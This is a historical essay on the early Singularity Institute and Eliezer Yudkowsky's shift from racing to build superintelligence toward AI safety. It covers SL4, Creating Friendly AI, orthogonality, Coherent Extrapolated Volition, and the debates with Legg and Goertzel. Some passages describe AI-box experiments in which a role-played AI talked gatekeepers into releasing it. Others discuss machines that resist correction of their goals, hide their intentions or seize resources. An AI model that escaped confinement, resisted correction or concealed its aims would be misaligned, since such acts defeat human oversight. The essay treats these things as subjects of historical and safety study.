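Most of the early work was writing. In May 2000, two months before the founding, Yudkowsky had released a new draft of "Coding a Transhuman AI", and in his announcement Yudkowsky (2000) declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Much of the design depended on separate modules for separate subjects. A module for a company's cash flow, for example, would:

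- *represent* the payments as data;
- *notice* simple facts about them, such as a repeated pattern;
- *understand* how those facts bear on a goal;
- *invent* a plan that meets the goal.

The rest of the system would supply general skills such as planning and prediction, so a programmer would only have to describe how cash flow behaves. This was a sketch of what a mind would need, and most of the difficulty lay in making "understand" and "invent" work. In the plan, Yudkowsky had admitted that Chrystalyn was "simply an idea" and had called his account of Flare vaporware, the industry's word for software announced before it exists.

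The institute started work on Flare in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was an "annotative" language, which stored programs and data in a format that made it easy to attach notes to any part of them. Yudkowsky hoped this would be closer to how people think, and that an AI could use it to examine its own code. He had chosen an early version as a possible first project because it was the most conventional item on his list and he could hand it to someone else. According to *Yudkowsky*, the Wikipedia copy, the institute quietly shelved Flare in less than a year, after deciding that inventing a language for AI only showed how poorly the institute understood the theory. *Timelines* dates the official cancellation to 2003.

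The institute was tiny. It could not take tax-deductible donations until April 2001, and it hired its second full-time employee, executive director Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. Two months later, in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) thanked the donors for March and April by name. Their gifts totaled about $9,000, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each. Emerson also sought large donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. *SIAI* (2011), Brandon Reinhart's review of the tax filings from 2002 on, shows that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and put him on a salary in 2006.

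In the same bulletin, Emerson wrote that the institute was not yet ready to start building its AI. Four years after its founding, and a year before Yudkowsky's preferred completion date, it had two confirmed members of a development team. Whatever its founders intended, there is little sign that their work had by then hastened superintelligence.

### SL4 and the shock levels

Yudkowsky's other project of 2000 was an email list called SL4, whose first message dates from 6 February. The name means "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much technological change a person can contemplate without shock. At level zero, people are comfortable with the technology already around them. Level one includes virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level two includes an end to ageing and travel between planets. Level three includes nanotechnology and human-level AI, which Extropians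 routinely discussed, and level four is the Singularity.

Readers could find their own level by asking what they could face with "calm acceptance". Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a short notice recommending the scale as a tool for spreading ideas, suggests that you have probably found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones "look flaky". Yudkowsky thought that people respond with enthusiasm to ideas one level above their own, and with wild enthusiasm or disbelief to ideas two levels above. He thought that ideas three levels above frighten them, and that ideas four levels above "can get you burned at the stake".

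That is sensible advice about audiences, but the scale is a flawed guide to who is right because it treats doubt about the Singularity as a kind of shock. Someone like Hanson or Max More, who had thought about the idea for years and still found the arguments weak, has no obvious place on the scale. The Foresight editors did warn that they were not endorsing any level as correct.

SL4 was moderated more tightly than the Extropian list.

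Yudkowsky preferred discussing advanced topics on the SL4 list to going over the basics again. When the list held its first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. The Extropy Institute lent the server for the chat. Members discussed superintelligence and existential risk, and Yudkowsky used the list to announce papers and appeal for staff. In April 2003 he told members that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract some by writing a book about rationality.

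One of the list's best-known arguments was about whether a superintelligence could be confined. Vinge had argued in 1993 that it would talk its way out of any prison. Yudkowsky offered to test whether a careful person could simply refuse to let it out. He would play the AI in a typed conversation, and a volunteer "gatekeeper" who was confident of saying no would try to keep him in. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same that July.

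These "AI-box" experiments are limited evidence. The gatekeepers came from Yudkowsky's own circle and knew that nothing terrible would follow if they gave in, and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. Still, two people who expected to hold out gave in to an opponent of merely human intelligence, which casts some doubt on any safety plan that relies on a guard's resolve.

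### Was it founded to accelerate AI?

MIRI now states on its history page that its founders had "the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explains that they assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. It also says in the update that its goal has always been a good long-term future. The two statements are compatible because in 2000 the founders thought speed was the way to get a good future.

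Documents from the time support this account, and it isn't flattering enough to suggest that MIRI has tidied up its past. "Accelerate" is if anything too mild, since it could mean helping the whole field along, which Yudkowsky had planned to do through open source before dropping the idea. As late as April 2001, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

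The tax filings look like evidence for the other side. American charities state their main purpose each year on the public Form 990, and Timelines has collected the institute's answers.

| Years | Stated purpose | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The institute will build the machine, and the machine must be Friendly |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence"; also to support research and foster a research community | It still intends to build, but other researchers now matter too |
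| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; to support research; to improve humanity's chance of "surviving future technological advances" | Theory comes first, and human survival becomes an explicit aim |
| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice | Someone else may well build the machine; the institute will do so only "as necessary" |

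The word "Friendly" in the first row does not show that the founders put safety first in July 2000. Charities fill in the form after the year it covers, so the institute probably wrote the 2000 entry in 2001, when Yudkowsky was finishing his long document *Creating Friendly AI*. Even if the wording does reflect the founders' aims in 2000, it commits the institute to building a self-improving Friendly AI, but not to waiting until they knew how to make one.

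The wording then changed gradually. In 2007 the institute adopted the term "artificial general intelligence", and Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build such a system, became its director of research. The 2010 version was the first that the institute could have fulfilled without building anything. By 2013 its main job was to influence how the technology turned out, whoever made it. None of the four versions committed the institute to slowing AI down.

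The tax forms also lagged behind what the institute was doing. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) already stated the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", two years before similar words appeared in the tax filing. The first wording on the forms stayed the same for seven years, even though the institute changed its mind about something fundamental during that time.

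### When did it turn to safety?

People who date the turn to 2001 can point to that year's publications. Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April and the finished version in June, along with a set of safety guidelines for AI projects. By April the institute was also starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other developers. So 2001 is a good date for when safety became part of the programme, but the programme's aim was still to bring about the Singularity directly.

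The dates 2002 to 2003 come mostly from later recollection. In its 2024 update, MIRI puts the shift in focus "around 2003", after Yudkowsky had concluded that he was completely wrong about intelligence and morality. On its history page, MIRI describes the change as happening between 2000 and 2003. Memory is unreliable for exact years, but a document from May 2004 supports the rough timing. In it, Emerson set out a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until the institute had *proven* that the result would be good for all of humanity. He said the theory of Friendliness had to be sufficiently complete before the AI project could responsibly begin.

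This was a major change. Under the plan of 2000, delay had been the main danger, but now the institute would accept delaying its own project until the safety theory was finished. It still wanted to move quickly, though. The same bulletin gives advice on how "to accelerate the singularity", and Emerson wrote that the safety theory was making strong progress.

The case for 2005 is that the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley that February, to be near its donors, and its staff gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere that year. Yudkowsky also wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom was co-editing. That makes 2005 a reasonable date for when the institute began to work publicly as a safety organisation, but it is too late for the change of policy, which Emerson had announced in 2004. If the turn to safety means refusing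 to build a superintelligence until you know it will be safe, 2003 is the best single guess, and the institute's own documents place the change between April 2001 and May 2004.

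## What changed Yudkowsky's mind?

In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about his own mistakes, later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). By his account, he first trusted any superintelligence to do what is right. He then added a fallback in case he was wrong, and he learned enough from working on it to see, in late 2002, that his original plan would have killed everyone.

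Yudkowsky is hard on himself in the posts, but they are a shaky guide to when things happened and in what order. He wrote them at least five years later to show how irrational beliefs survive, and stories told to make a point tend to get tidier. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he can't stand rereading his old work. Much of that work survives, and parts of it contradict his later account.

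### The mistake as he remembers it

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls someone objecting that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He took this for denial. He had built his own ethics by thinking hard, and nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he concluded that more intelligence meant more morality. But the chimpanzee example shows only that ethics takes some intelligence, not that enough intelligence guarantees ethics.

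He was also slow to listen to warnings. At nine he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to 1970s predictions of famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Raised in Technophilia* that he grew up assuming that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits either wanted easy applause or hoped to regulate it out of existence.

Yudkowsky's best diagnosis concerns his old wager, which set aside the possibility of a meaningless universe because every outcome in it would be worth zero. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he points out that this possibility would drop out even if every outcome were worth 100, because it would add the same amount to every choice. The wager's real flaw was an unstated assumption that "right" means whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to accept. If no such argument exists, people still care whether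 they live, but argument alone won't make a machine care.

Yudkowsky's posts to the Extropians in March 1999 were less confident than he later remembered. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls treating all movement towards superintelligence as a pure good "without a hint of danger". But in one of the posts he wrote that whether superintelligences would treat people well was a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He wanted to hurry anyway, because he thought the chance of this good outcome was about ten times larger than the chances of all the others combined. In another post, which den Otter, a regular opponent on the list, quoted back at him, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of making it. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a runaway seed AI and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015.

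The younger Yudkowsky knew the machine might kill everyone, but he hardly considered that it might do so for no good reason. That same month he wrote of having enough superintelligence to reach the same truth from any starting ideas. On that view, extinction would at least be the correct answer to a question too hard for humans. He did mention that a mind's starting point might still matter late in its development, but he was more worried about the first enhanced human running amok.

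### A fallback for a meaningless universe

Yudkowsky's first doubt, by his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, came in 2000, when he wondered whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He could easily answer that in a meaningless universe nothing is right, including respecting their wishes. But those people would still have a reason now to oppose his project and back a rival that promised to spare them, and the conflict could hinder his project if life did have meaning after all. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to live. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for something Atkins might regret.

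This looked to Yudkowsky like a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory, and he set out to fix it. He now thinks his reasons mattered much less than the attempt itself, because he was trying for the first time to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use, without leaving the hard part to the superintelligence.

Yudkowsky set out the patch in a message of 12 March 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000). If all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same ultimate goal, he wrote, there is nothing anyone can do about it. If they don't, it should be possible to build a mind with "momentum", a set of instructions it follows for lack of anything better to do. He called this mind the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would let everyone upload themselves (copy their minds into computers) and grow as intelligent as they liked, while stopping them from harming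 one another. He told den Otter that supporting the Sysop was the rational choice whatever den Otter's goals were.

That fits the memory fairly well, since the fallback was an offer to someone with a reason to oppose the project. The part about Atkins fits less well, because the institute did not exist until July, so he can't have been funding it when Yudkowsky made the offer in March. Yudkowsky may have had the thought more than once, or his memory may have merged two episodes. Den Otter, who had argued with him for months, doesn't appear in the 2008 post about the fallback.

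Den Otter answered the next day with objections that still hold up. He asked who would monitor the Sysop, since a flaw or glitch could turn it into almost anything. He compared wanting to look after humans to having a favourite colour, an arbitrary preference that doesn't follow from logic. He also pointed out that if only an unrestricted superintelligence can discover what is right, it is inconsistent for a programmer to build in a rule against harming people, because that means claiming to know what is right already.

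### Creating Friendly AI

The patch grew into a nearly book-length design, published on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Ben Goertzel, later a critic of the institute's caution, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The design had to keep working however far the AI improved, so he ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false.

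He also rejected the usual picture of an AI as a resentful servant held down by rules. He argued that selfishness and the urge to rebel evolved in humans, and that an AI wouldn't have them unless someone put them there. In his design, Friendliness is the AI's top goal, and everything else, including its own survival, has value only as a means to it. In principle, the AI would want the project to succeed as much as its programmers do.

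Yudkowsky thought an AI could settle much of what looks like disagreement about goals, because it is really disagreement about facts. He imagined a country where the main political question is which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left, both because they want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI controlling traffic would find out which side is safer and use it, without anyone having to write "drive on the right" into its goals.

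The boldest idea was to have the AI treat its goal as something it could be wrong about. In an ordinary program, the goal is whatever the programmers type in. Suppose they tell a machine to make people smile and later realise this was a mistake. If the machine can foresee that a correction would lead to fewer smiles, it has a reason to resist. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the programmers' words as evidence about the goal they were trying to describe, and their corrections as better evidence.

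The arithmetic is ordinary probability. Say the AI is 90% confident that description A of Friendliness is right and gives 10% to description B. Then the programmers announce that they meant B. Suppose they would say this 90% of the time if B were right, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if A were. The AI's new confidence in B is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

and it now leans towards B without anybody having forced it. The numbers are invented, but they show why such a machine would want to hear that it was wrong.

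Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to examine what had produced the programmers' statements, so that it could tell a considered moral judgement from a prejudice or a typing error. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if *all* the programmers had misunderstood what that was. If someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would redesign itself to match.

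The weak point is the part of the AI that determines how words and corrections relate to its goal. If that part is wrong, the AI will also misinterpret every correction and won't detect the error. Yudkowsky discusses a related worry, that an AI asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process. He replied that the story shocks us only because we know this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how we know it might need no compromises in its design. But he needed the AI to care about people's objections, and it could understand them without caring and carry on calculating.

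In 2008 Yudkowsky remembered thinking of Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He sounds more worried in the 2001 text, which says that the future of humanity is at stake and that failure could be as large as success. Perhaps he was writing for readers who had never shared his faith in superintelligence, or his views had already changed more than he later recognized.

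Either way, Yudkowsky didn't slow down. His table of contents for the policy chapter puts minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, which means giving up a dangerous technology altogether. By his later account, he dropped the open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. The fallback had made it easier to doubt the old theory, because he could go from 10% doubt to 20% without feeling that everything was lost. It also meant he never had a single shock large enough to make him reconsider the plan.

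### The optimization process

Yudkowsky says the shock came from a science fiction story he was trying to write. In 2002 he had drafted a long paper on general intelligence that contrasted human foresight with natural selection, which produces designs without it. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that his proposed AI looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably couldn't build a completely alien one because they wouldn't understand it well enough.

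The unfinished story contained a device, a physical effect that made a chosen outcome happen by constraining the events leading up to it. The device was neither a mind nor a product of evolution. He now had three very different things that did the same job, and he used the term "optimization process" for anything that restricts the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes.

This can sound like a grand name for "achieving goals", and he concedes that it may seem obvious, but the wording changed what he could think. If you picture an AI as someone with goals, it seems natural to add that a wise agent would question them, or would notice that its programmers had meant something else. Neither idea makes sense for the device in the story, which produces whatever outcome someone has set without evaluating whether that outcome was a good idea.

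He then pictured a superintelligence in the same way. Information comes in, a model predicts what each possible action would lead to, a formula scores the results, and instructions go out. With a different formula, the same machinery would steer the world toward a different outcome. When he reexamined his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, leaving computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. It would help a machine built to search for the meaning of life to collect resources first, and if there were no such meaning, the machine would never get past that stage.

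### Orthogonality

The idea he had reached is now usually called orthogonality, after a name Bostrom gave it in 2012. It holds that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The reasoning goes:

1. To plan, a machine needs a way of predicting outcomes and a way of ranking them.
2. Its predictions can be equally good whatever ranking it uses.
3. **So** making it more intelligent makes it better at getting what it ranks highly, but doesn't by itself change the ranking.

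Take a machine that can choose between three plans.

| Plan | Effect on human lives | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| Build a hospital | 10,000 saved | None |
| Build a paperclip factory | None | 1 billion |
| Melt down the existing hospitals for wire | 10,000 lost | 2 billion |

The machine builds the hospital if it ranks plans by lives and melts the hospitals down if it ranks them by paperclips, even though every number in the table is the same for both versions. Extra intelligence makes the paperclip version more dangerous here, because a less intelligent machine might have overlooked the third plan.

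Bostrom made paperclips the standard example in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. This is a more vivid version of the park benches he had brought up in the 1998 debate. The example uses a pointless goal to counter the tempting assumption that a brilliant mind would notice the pointlessness and stop.

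Yudkowsky argues that a machine able to edit its own code would still keep its goal. He compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people killed. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would keep that goal because it would predict that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

The main objection comes from philosophers who believe in objective moral truths. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain on every day except Tuesday and would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. The man seems unreasonable, not just unusual. If a preference like that can be irrational, a sufficiently rational mind should drop it, and should also stop wanting to make paperclips once it understands that suffering matters and paperclips don't.

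In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates knowing what is good from being moved by it. Plenty of people accept an argument that they should give more to charity and then don't give. If an AI could be like them, moral truth may well exist, but it won't protect anybody. The objection is reassuring only if moral truth changes what a mind *does*. This amounts to predicting that aliens and AIs would come to agree with us on ethics much as they would on arithmetic, and Carlsmith notes that few moral realists want to rely on that prediction.

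If you copied a machine that always does the right thing and reversed its ranking of outcomes, the copy would have the same knowledge and plan just as well, but it would pick the worst outcome available. Even if the copy isn't fully rational, as a moral realist might say, it would still be extremely good at achieving its goals, just as Parfit's man can book all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. To be safe from the copy, you'd need a reason to think that its intelligence would lead it to restore the original ranking.

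Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It doesn't establish how likely a given project is to produce a paperclip maximiser, or what goals a particular method of building AI would lead to. Someone can accept it and still expect things to go well. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. To argue that disaster was likely, Yudkowsky needed a second claim, that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to improve itself, gather resources and hide its intentions. Such a machine could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. But orthogonality alone was enough reason to abandon the plan of the 1990s.

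### "I'm not ready"

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky says he avoided telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have been flattering. He also refused the excuse that he had no working code. He had intended to build the gun, load it and pull the trigger, and he thought that was bad enough. The excuse was accurate, since the institute had little more than essays and an unfinished programming language, but he was judging his decisions. He was lucky only in being nowhere near able to carry them out.

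Yudkowsky decided that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." That was hard to say among people trying to build general AI, who gave credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write it once they had funding. They had no respected role for someone who intended to build a superintelligence but was still working out how.

Yudkowsky says he had also never felt that failure was really possible. He compares himself to a teenager who knows about car crashes but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would turn out well by itself. Carlsmith sees his change of mind as part of a larger loss of trust. Having given up the God of his Orthodox Jewish family as a child, Yudkowsky now stopped believing that intelligence would look after people in God's place.

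The new view also undid his case for rushing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. He now thought that humanity's chance of surviving a superintelligence was close to zero if its builders didn't know how to give it the right goal. If that chance were 1%, and the chance of surviving were 5% if a superweapon came first, then raising the odds of superintelligence coming first from 40% to 60% would cut humanity's overall chance of survival from 3.4% to 2.6%. In 2008 he wrote that he had been able to tolerate the risk of rushing only because he didn't know enough to see how large it was.

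Records from the time mostly support his date, though he stopped less completely than his account suggests. His website disowns everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". A commenter under the 2008 post found a statement from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research into enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would fund it with at least $100 million a year. He said he was sticking with AI because nobody would, and computers kept getting faster. By April 2003 he was looking for brilliant programmers, though he had given up on building the machine before he understood it.

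### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By May 2004 he had a new answer to what the machine should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides the problem into keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and specifying goals in a way that doesn't automatically kill everyone. He thought the last was the hard part. An AI that earns reward when a user presses a button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its reward, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. He thought destroying humanity was much easier, because people only had to tinker until something started to improve itself, and faster computers reduced the skill they needed.

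The proposal itself covers the second problem. Yudkowsky introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and he wanted an AI to apply the idea to the whole of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where the answers agree.

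He defined three ways this can go wrong:

- *Spread* means that the answer is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on choices the person hasn't made yet.
- *Muddle* means that the person's wishes conflict, as with someone who will complain whether or not they get a banana.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are today.

A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. The AI should also require much more agreement to do something than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is no reason to feed it to everyone now, but it might be a reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too confused to work out, a young AI should call a programmer or shut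 itself down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky explains in *Morality as Fixed Computation* that an AI told to do what people want could satisfy that instruction by changing what they want. Extrapolating from people as they are now is meant to prevent this. He says the essay roughly follows the route by which he reached his later views.

In both his 1996 plan and his 2004 plan, Yudkowsky left it to a greater mind to discover what is right rather than writing the answer himself. The later plan was for that mind to discover what *we* would think is right, with the search tied to human beings so that it couldn't end with the universe turned into spare parts. This is an improvement, but it depends on people's wishes converging when they know more, and they might not. Well-informed people disagree about God, liberty and animals, and some of those disagreements may get sharper with thought. Yudkowsky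 called some of his own definitions ad hoc and warned that arguing about the goal was a distraction while nobody could reliably give a machine any goal.

Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence. In the same document, he hoped the institute would find the money and the people, solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else built one carelessly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told him in 2008 that a project working this way was unlikely to be first, but Yudkowsky kept to the plan. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), he said that civilization wasn't dealing with the problem by itself, "so our mission: just go do it". He didn't call for everyone to halt until years later.

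### Did others see it first?

Several people had warned about the dangers of AI before Yudkowsky changed his mind, some of them long before. Muehlhauser's history of the subject includes a 1959 remark by I. J. Good that very intelligent machines might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. This is close to the idea of Friendly AI, which came four decades later. In 1993 Vinge warned of extinction, and in 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians that a brilliant mind could have worthless goals.

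Den Otter was the most persistent critic on the list. In July 1999 he called building a seed AI and hoping it would be kind "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that he used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity down. Den Otter also attacked the comparison with nanotechnology. He argued that people might be able to flee or fight tiny machines but not a superhuman mind, so AI left much less room for error. He wanted to delay AI for about twenty years if he could, and to use it only as a last resort.

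Den Otter's alternative was much less persuasive than his warning. He proposed that a limited group upload themselves at the same time, so that none of them got ahead of the others, and then perhaps help everyone else. In March 2000 he and Yudkowsky were still arguing about whether a group of a thousand could do this. As den Otter quotes him, Yudkowsky thought that only one person could end up benefiting, which gave each member a 0.1% chance. Den Otter described part of the quarrel as egoism against altruism, and he said that people owe their first loyalty to themselves. Someone who thought he was working to save the whole species could easily dismiss den Otter as selfish, even though den Otter was right about the danger.

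That may be why the warnings had so little effect at the time. Yudkowsky says he was skilled at refuting people but never used that skill on his own ideas. The objections were available in 1998 and 1999, and he had answers ready for them. He changed his mind after two or three years of trying to write down the details, and he would probably have taken longer if he had thought at the start that the whole plan was in question.

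Yudkowsky's story explains a good deal about the institute but much less about the wider movement. In 2000 the institute was a handful of people, and its one researcher set the programme, so when he changed his mind the programme changed too. Bostrom didn't need converting, because he had never assumed that intelligence brings good values. Many of the people who joined the cause after 2008 found it through Yudkowsky's later writing and had never been in a hurry to build superintelligence. Others on the same mailing lists as Yudkowsky read the same arguments and knew the same people, but still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

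## Who in the same circles rejected the turn to safety, and why?

Several people who knew Yudkowsky's arguments well and shared his belief in superintelligence still thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who were trying to create superintelligence, wanted to build general AI and learn about its dangers along the way. Robin Hanson doubted that any single machine could suddenly take over. Max More thought that too much caution was itself deadly. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis were prepared to see machines replace humanity.

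### Building in order to learn

Legg, a machine learning researcher who would soon co-found DeepMind, objected to Yudkowsky's plan in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post about his own folly. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky would find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities). Legg thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so someone else would build one first.

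Yudkowsky replied that the two jobs couldn't be separated, because "do the right thing" determines how you build the whole AI and isn't a module you can add to it. He had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked fatal if ignored, and other AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He advised forgetting about rivals completely, because people who worry about time are tempted to solve slightly less than the whole problem, and a partial solution won't work.

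Legg was not persuaded. He thought Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to affect anyone's future because it was small and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that safety is a very small target, and a project that misses it slightly has missed it completely. Yudkowsky liked Nesov's replies so much that he joked about someone channelling him.

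Some invented numbers show where they disagreed. Suppose a project that solves safety first has a 5% chance of winning the race, and its machine is 90% likely to be safe. A project that works on safety as it builds has a 30% chance of winning, with a machine that is 40% likely to be safe. If anyone else wins, the chance is 10%. The overall chances of a safe outcome are

safety first: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

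build and learn: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%

and Legg is right. But if unfinished safety work is almost worthless, so that the 40% becomes 2% and the 10% becomes 1%, the safety-first plan gives about 5% and the other about 1%. Yudkowsky is then right, although everyone probably dies either way. This is a dispute about facts, and it mostly comes down to how much protection a half-solved safety problem gives you.

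Legg took the idea further the next year in a blog post, quoted on LessWrong as *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. He compared pursuing a single, highly constrained design to betting on one horse, and expected it to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop the ones that got stuck and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the effort would go into making its design as safe as possible.

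Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research, wrote a longer attack after its supporters filled the comments on his blog. One of them told him that going ahead with an AGI without being 100% sure of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He objected to the much stronger claim that it very probably *would*, unless its makers had something close to a proof of safety. He said he could find no clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself:

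1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
3. Above a certain level, an AI is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI started out provably Friendly, this will very probably end with one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

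He found the first point plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some feeling of connection with other minds. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had survived many changes. He thought a very fast takeoff was possible only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

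In *Ben Goertzel*, a LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one commenter thought Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. According to the commenter, the worry was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to put roughly human values into a machine, more than that those values would later drift. That seems a fair correction, and Goertzel partly agreed with it elsewhere in the essay, where he called human values "nebulous and fuzzy".

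Goertzel used that fuzziness to argue against the idea of a proof. Even if someone proved that a machine would always pursue a goal *G*, nobody knew how to write "safety" as a precise *G*. A proof would also rest on current physics, which may change. He thought a design he had sketched, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. In the 2008 comments, Yudkowsky had asked for less than certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant and a mathematical proof that the AI started out with it, assuming its chips worked properly. Goertzel's objection that nobody knew how to specify *G* applies to that request too.

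Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and helpers for scientists, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He was more worried about nasty people misusing early AGI than about the AGI itself. He also thought that refusing to build AGI harmed people, and suggested "you're killing my grandma" as a reply to the Holocaust comment.

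Very little of this disagreement was about values. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, listed views he shared with Goertzel, beginning with the beliefs that involuntary death is bad, that technology can prevent it, and that people can improve themselves by merging with machines. They still disagreed about whether to write the code.

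The field went the way Legg and Goertzel wanted. Companies build AI systems, study how they behave and try to fix what goes wrong, and nobody has produced the proof Yudkowsky hoped for. But the last step of Goertzel's plan, where humanity looks at the evidence and chooses together, hasn't happened. Legg still works on the problem. In a December talk, *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AGI safety for about twenty years and suggested that the best approach might be "to do the obvious thing". He wanted an AGI at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, and he asked the audience to tell him what was wrong with the idea.

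Yudkowsky has become gloomier. On 9 January 2026 he joined an unmoderated online discussion with Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, three old acquaintances from the Extropian list. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the event, he said that the field had gone straight to black boxes, systems whose makers can't see how they work. He said that watching people handle them had made him doubt that even a transparent design would now save the situation. Sandberg suggested that several imperfect safeguards might be enough together, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up, but conceded that they would eventually fail. This is much the same disagreement as the one with Legg in 2008, about whether partial safety is worth having.

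### Would one machine take over?

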